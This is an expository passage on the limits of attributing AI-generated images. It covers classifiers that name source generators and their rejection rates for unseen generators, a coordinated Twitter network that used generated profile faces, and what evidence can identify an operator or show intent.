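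Bongini and colleagues added such a rule and tested it on images from ten generators that were not in the networks' training data. They set each threshold so that the network would wrongly reject 5% of undamaged images from the listed generators.

| Network | Listed generators named correctly, original → after three changes | Unseen generators rejected, original → after three changes |
|---|---|---|
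| XceptionNet | 100% → 43% | 70% → 64% |
| DE-FAKE | 86% → 65% | 52% → 49% |
| Vision transformer | 93% → 87% | 37% → 17% |

The vision transformer was the best at identifying which known generator had made a damaged image, but it also attributed 83% of the damaged images from unknown generators to known ones. XceptionNet rejected far more of the images from unknown generators, but once images were damaged, it could name the generator for fewer than half of those from known generators. An investigator who saw only a network's accuracy on known generators, or only its rejection rate for unknown ones, would get a very misleading impression of it.

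More recent work on the same images has not removed the problem. In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) named the right generator for 96.7% of portraits from the ten listed generators, but rejected only 48% of those from the ten unlisted ones. At these rates, if an investigator had 1,000 generated portraits, half of them from unlisted generators, the system would name a generator for about 733. About 260 of those names, more than a third, would be wrong because the true generator was not on the list.

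Livne and colleagues trained a network on 17 generators and held back ten to test whether it could reject images from generators it had not seen. It averaged 0.875 on a measure that combines naming known generators correctly with rejecting unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. It did worst on fine-tuned models, which people make by training an existing generator a little further. Their images keep most of the original generator's texture, so the network named a related model with high confidence. This situation is common because open model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of variants.

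Even a correct rejection does not identify the unknown generator, as *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) makes explicit. A program can still group the rejected images so that those from the same unknown source end up together. Infantino and colleagues' program sorted its rejected portraits into ten groups, and 88% of the portraits were in a group dominated by their own generator. In a separate test on all the images from unseen generators, that share fell from 89% to 29% after three changes to the images. Grouping may therefore link a set of original files, but it is unreliable for copies that have circulated.

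According to *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), most methods need retraining before they can identify images from a new generator. Livne and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their network, which took about two minutes. The network then identified the ten added generators correctly 85% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 96% to 93%. Somebody still has to notice the new generator and collect labelled images from it before retraining.

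### From a generator to its user

Knowing which generator made an image hardly narrows the search for a person when the generator is popular. If 50 million people use it, even a perfect identification leaves 50 million people who could have made the image, and the person who posted it may have received it from any of them. The same is true when a watermark identifies the generator.

An investigator can still use the generator's name to work out whom to ask. A company that runs its generator as an online service may keep records of what each customer made, and could search them for the image. But there may be no such records if someone downloaded the model and ran it at home. Identifying a fine-tuned model with only a few dozen users would narrow the search much more, but the classifier is most likely to mistake such a model for a popular related one.

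The generated faces in the Twitter study came from This Person Does Not Exist, a website anyone can open, so tracing a profile picture to it reveals almost nothing about who chose the picture. The researchers learned much more from the accounts.

### A coordinated network on Twitter

*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* examined the 7,723 accounts its detector flagged. More than half were created in 2023, within about ten weeks of the data collection, compared with 6% of the other accounts. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the flagged accounts, compared with 5% of a random sample of the others.

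The researchers grouped the accounts' tweets by meaning, and one group contained almost half of the English tweets from accounts that had since disappeared. Each tweet mentioned a user, continued with a few English words that made no sense together, and ended with a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful". The tweets came from 1,579 accounts with a great deal in common:

- All but three opened between 16 and 20 February 2023, up to 754 of them on one day.
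- 94.9% had exactly 106 followers, and 95.3% followed exactly two accounts.
- The usernames combined German-sounding first names and surnames, often with digits.
- 67% had the same Arabic display name, which advertised a discount code for two online shops.
- 99.2% used a profile picture that also appeared on another flagged account.

Any one of these similarities might have an innocent explanation, but unrelated people are very unlikely to have produced all of them. The repeated pictures are particularly strong evidence that the accounts are connected, because the website generates a new face at each visit, and two strangers who went there separately would not get the same one. The reuse suggests that the accounts drew on a shared stock of pictures. The researchers had to find duplicates to see this, because classifying each picture as AI-generated would not have revealed it.

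The evidence for coordination is strong, but it does not establish who coordinated the accounts or why. The links in the tweets no longer worked, but the researchers guessed that they had led to malicious websites. They then found Arabic tweets about literature with the same hashtag and the same kind of nonsense sentence. The 1,806 accounts that posted them had the same peculiarities and probably included many of the earlier accounts. Because of the books and the discount code, the researchers suggested that those links might have led to shops instead. Malicious websites and online shops imply quite different operators, and the researchers did not identify any.

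The clues about nationality are also weak, because anyone can type them into a profile. The accounts had German-sounding names, an Arabic display name, a Chinese hashtag and, in many cases, a stated location in Saudi Arabia. The discount code does not show that either shop was involved, since an outside marketer could have promoted it. The accounts were mass-created, but a supplier may have made them and sold them to one or more customers who wrote the tweets.

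The size of the network is uncertain too. The study's sample would have missed accounts that used other kinds of picture or seldom tweeted. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the study, because Twitter restricted access to its data in June 2023.

### Evidence for naming an operator

An investigator usually needs non-public records to connect an account to a person. A platform may know the IP addresses and devices used to log in, the recovery phone number or email address, and the card used to pay for advertising. Several accounts that share a device and a payment card are probably under common control, and the card may reveal the cardholder's name. These records can still be misleading, because people hide their IP addresses, use stolen cards or hire contractors to run the accounts.

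According to *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, a network that Facebook removed in late 2019 had more than 900 accounts, pages and groups, some with AI-generated profile pictures, and had spent over $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump. Outsiders could examine the faces, but these were weak evidence of who ran the network because they might have come from a website open to everyone. The advertisements were a much better lead, because somebody had to pay for them and Facebook had to process the payments.

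When a platform or a government names the operator of a network, outsiders can usually check only part of the case. If the investigators publish the account names and posts, outsiders can confirm that the accounts opened together, repeated the same text or reused the same pictures. This can show that a network existed, but not who ran it. Outsiders cannot check the login and payment records unless the investigators release them or a court case makes them public. They can check the operator's identity if there is independent evidence, such as a company register, a leaked contract or an admission by somebody who worked on the campaign.

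The political content of the posts is weaker evidence. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* cites investigations that found many networks with generated faces promoting a state's interests. A government might run such a network itself, but a contractor, a sympathetic volunteer or someone who wanted to embarrass that government could publish the same posts.

Knowing who published an image doesn't always reveal who edited it. The White House published an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, for example, but staff records, the editing file or a witness would be needed to identify the employee or contractor who altered it.

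### Intent

The same image can be used for a joke, an advertisement or a fraud, so no detector can measure intent. Mango's openly labelled fashion pictures and a fabricated disaster scene may both get a high score. A generated face on a profile does not prove bad intent either, since some people may want to keep their own face off the internet. The Twitter researchers manually reviewed 1,000 of the flagged accounts that were still active a year later and found that 36% posted mainly about politics and 33% about finance, mostly cryptocurrency. Many sincere users also post about these topics, so the figures don't establish the accounts' motives.

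Intent can also change as an image spreads. One person may make a picture as satire, a second may crop out the label and present it as news, and a third may believe it and pass it on. The pixels may be almost identical in all three posts. The crop is some evidence that the second person meant to deceive, but they could also have cut off the label by accident while fitting the picture to a screen.

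Better evidence of intent comes from what people wrote and did. A message that asks for a fake photograph of a named politician shows what the sender wanted. A payment for spreading the picture might too, if the invoice describes the work. Someone who deletes the picture after a correction and posts the correction was more likely to have been mistaken. A person who learns that it is fake and then reposts it from several accounts probably meant to deceive.
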